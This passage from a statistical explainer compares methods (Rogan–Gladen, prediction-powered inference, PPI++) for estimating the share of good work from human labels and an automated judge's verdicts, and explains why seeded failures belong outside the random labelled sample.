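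The table shows the standard error of each method's estimate of the share of good work, in percentage points, for the example judge and for a judge with a TPR and TNR of 95%. The standard errors come from the published variance formulas. In both cases, there are 200 human labels on random items and judge verdicts on 4,000 others, 7.5% of which are bad.

| Method | Example judge | Judge with 95% TPR and TNR |
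|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula plus 200 seeded failures | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| PPI++ | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The example judge's 4,000 verdicts add only about as much information as 12 more human labels would, so the best method is barely better than ignoring the judge. The better judge's verdicts add about as much as 210 more labels would. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using for this purpose if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2. For the example judge, it is 0.06.

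Arawjo's corrected analysis of the essays found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.31). Across 300 random draws of the labelled essays, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, which is the expected rate for a test at the 5% level when no difference exists.

The labelled sample has to be random, so it should not include seeded failures. If the developer added 200 of them to the 200 random items, the judge would appear to overrate the work by 38 points, and the corrected pass rate would fall to about 56%. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use seeded failures if the judge catches them as often as real ones, because it treats good and bad items separately. A developer who has both a random sample and seeded failures should use the sample to estimate the overall failure rate and the seeded failures to find out which kinds of bad work the judge passes.
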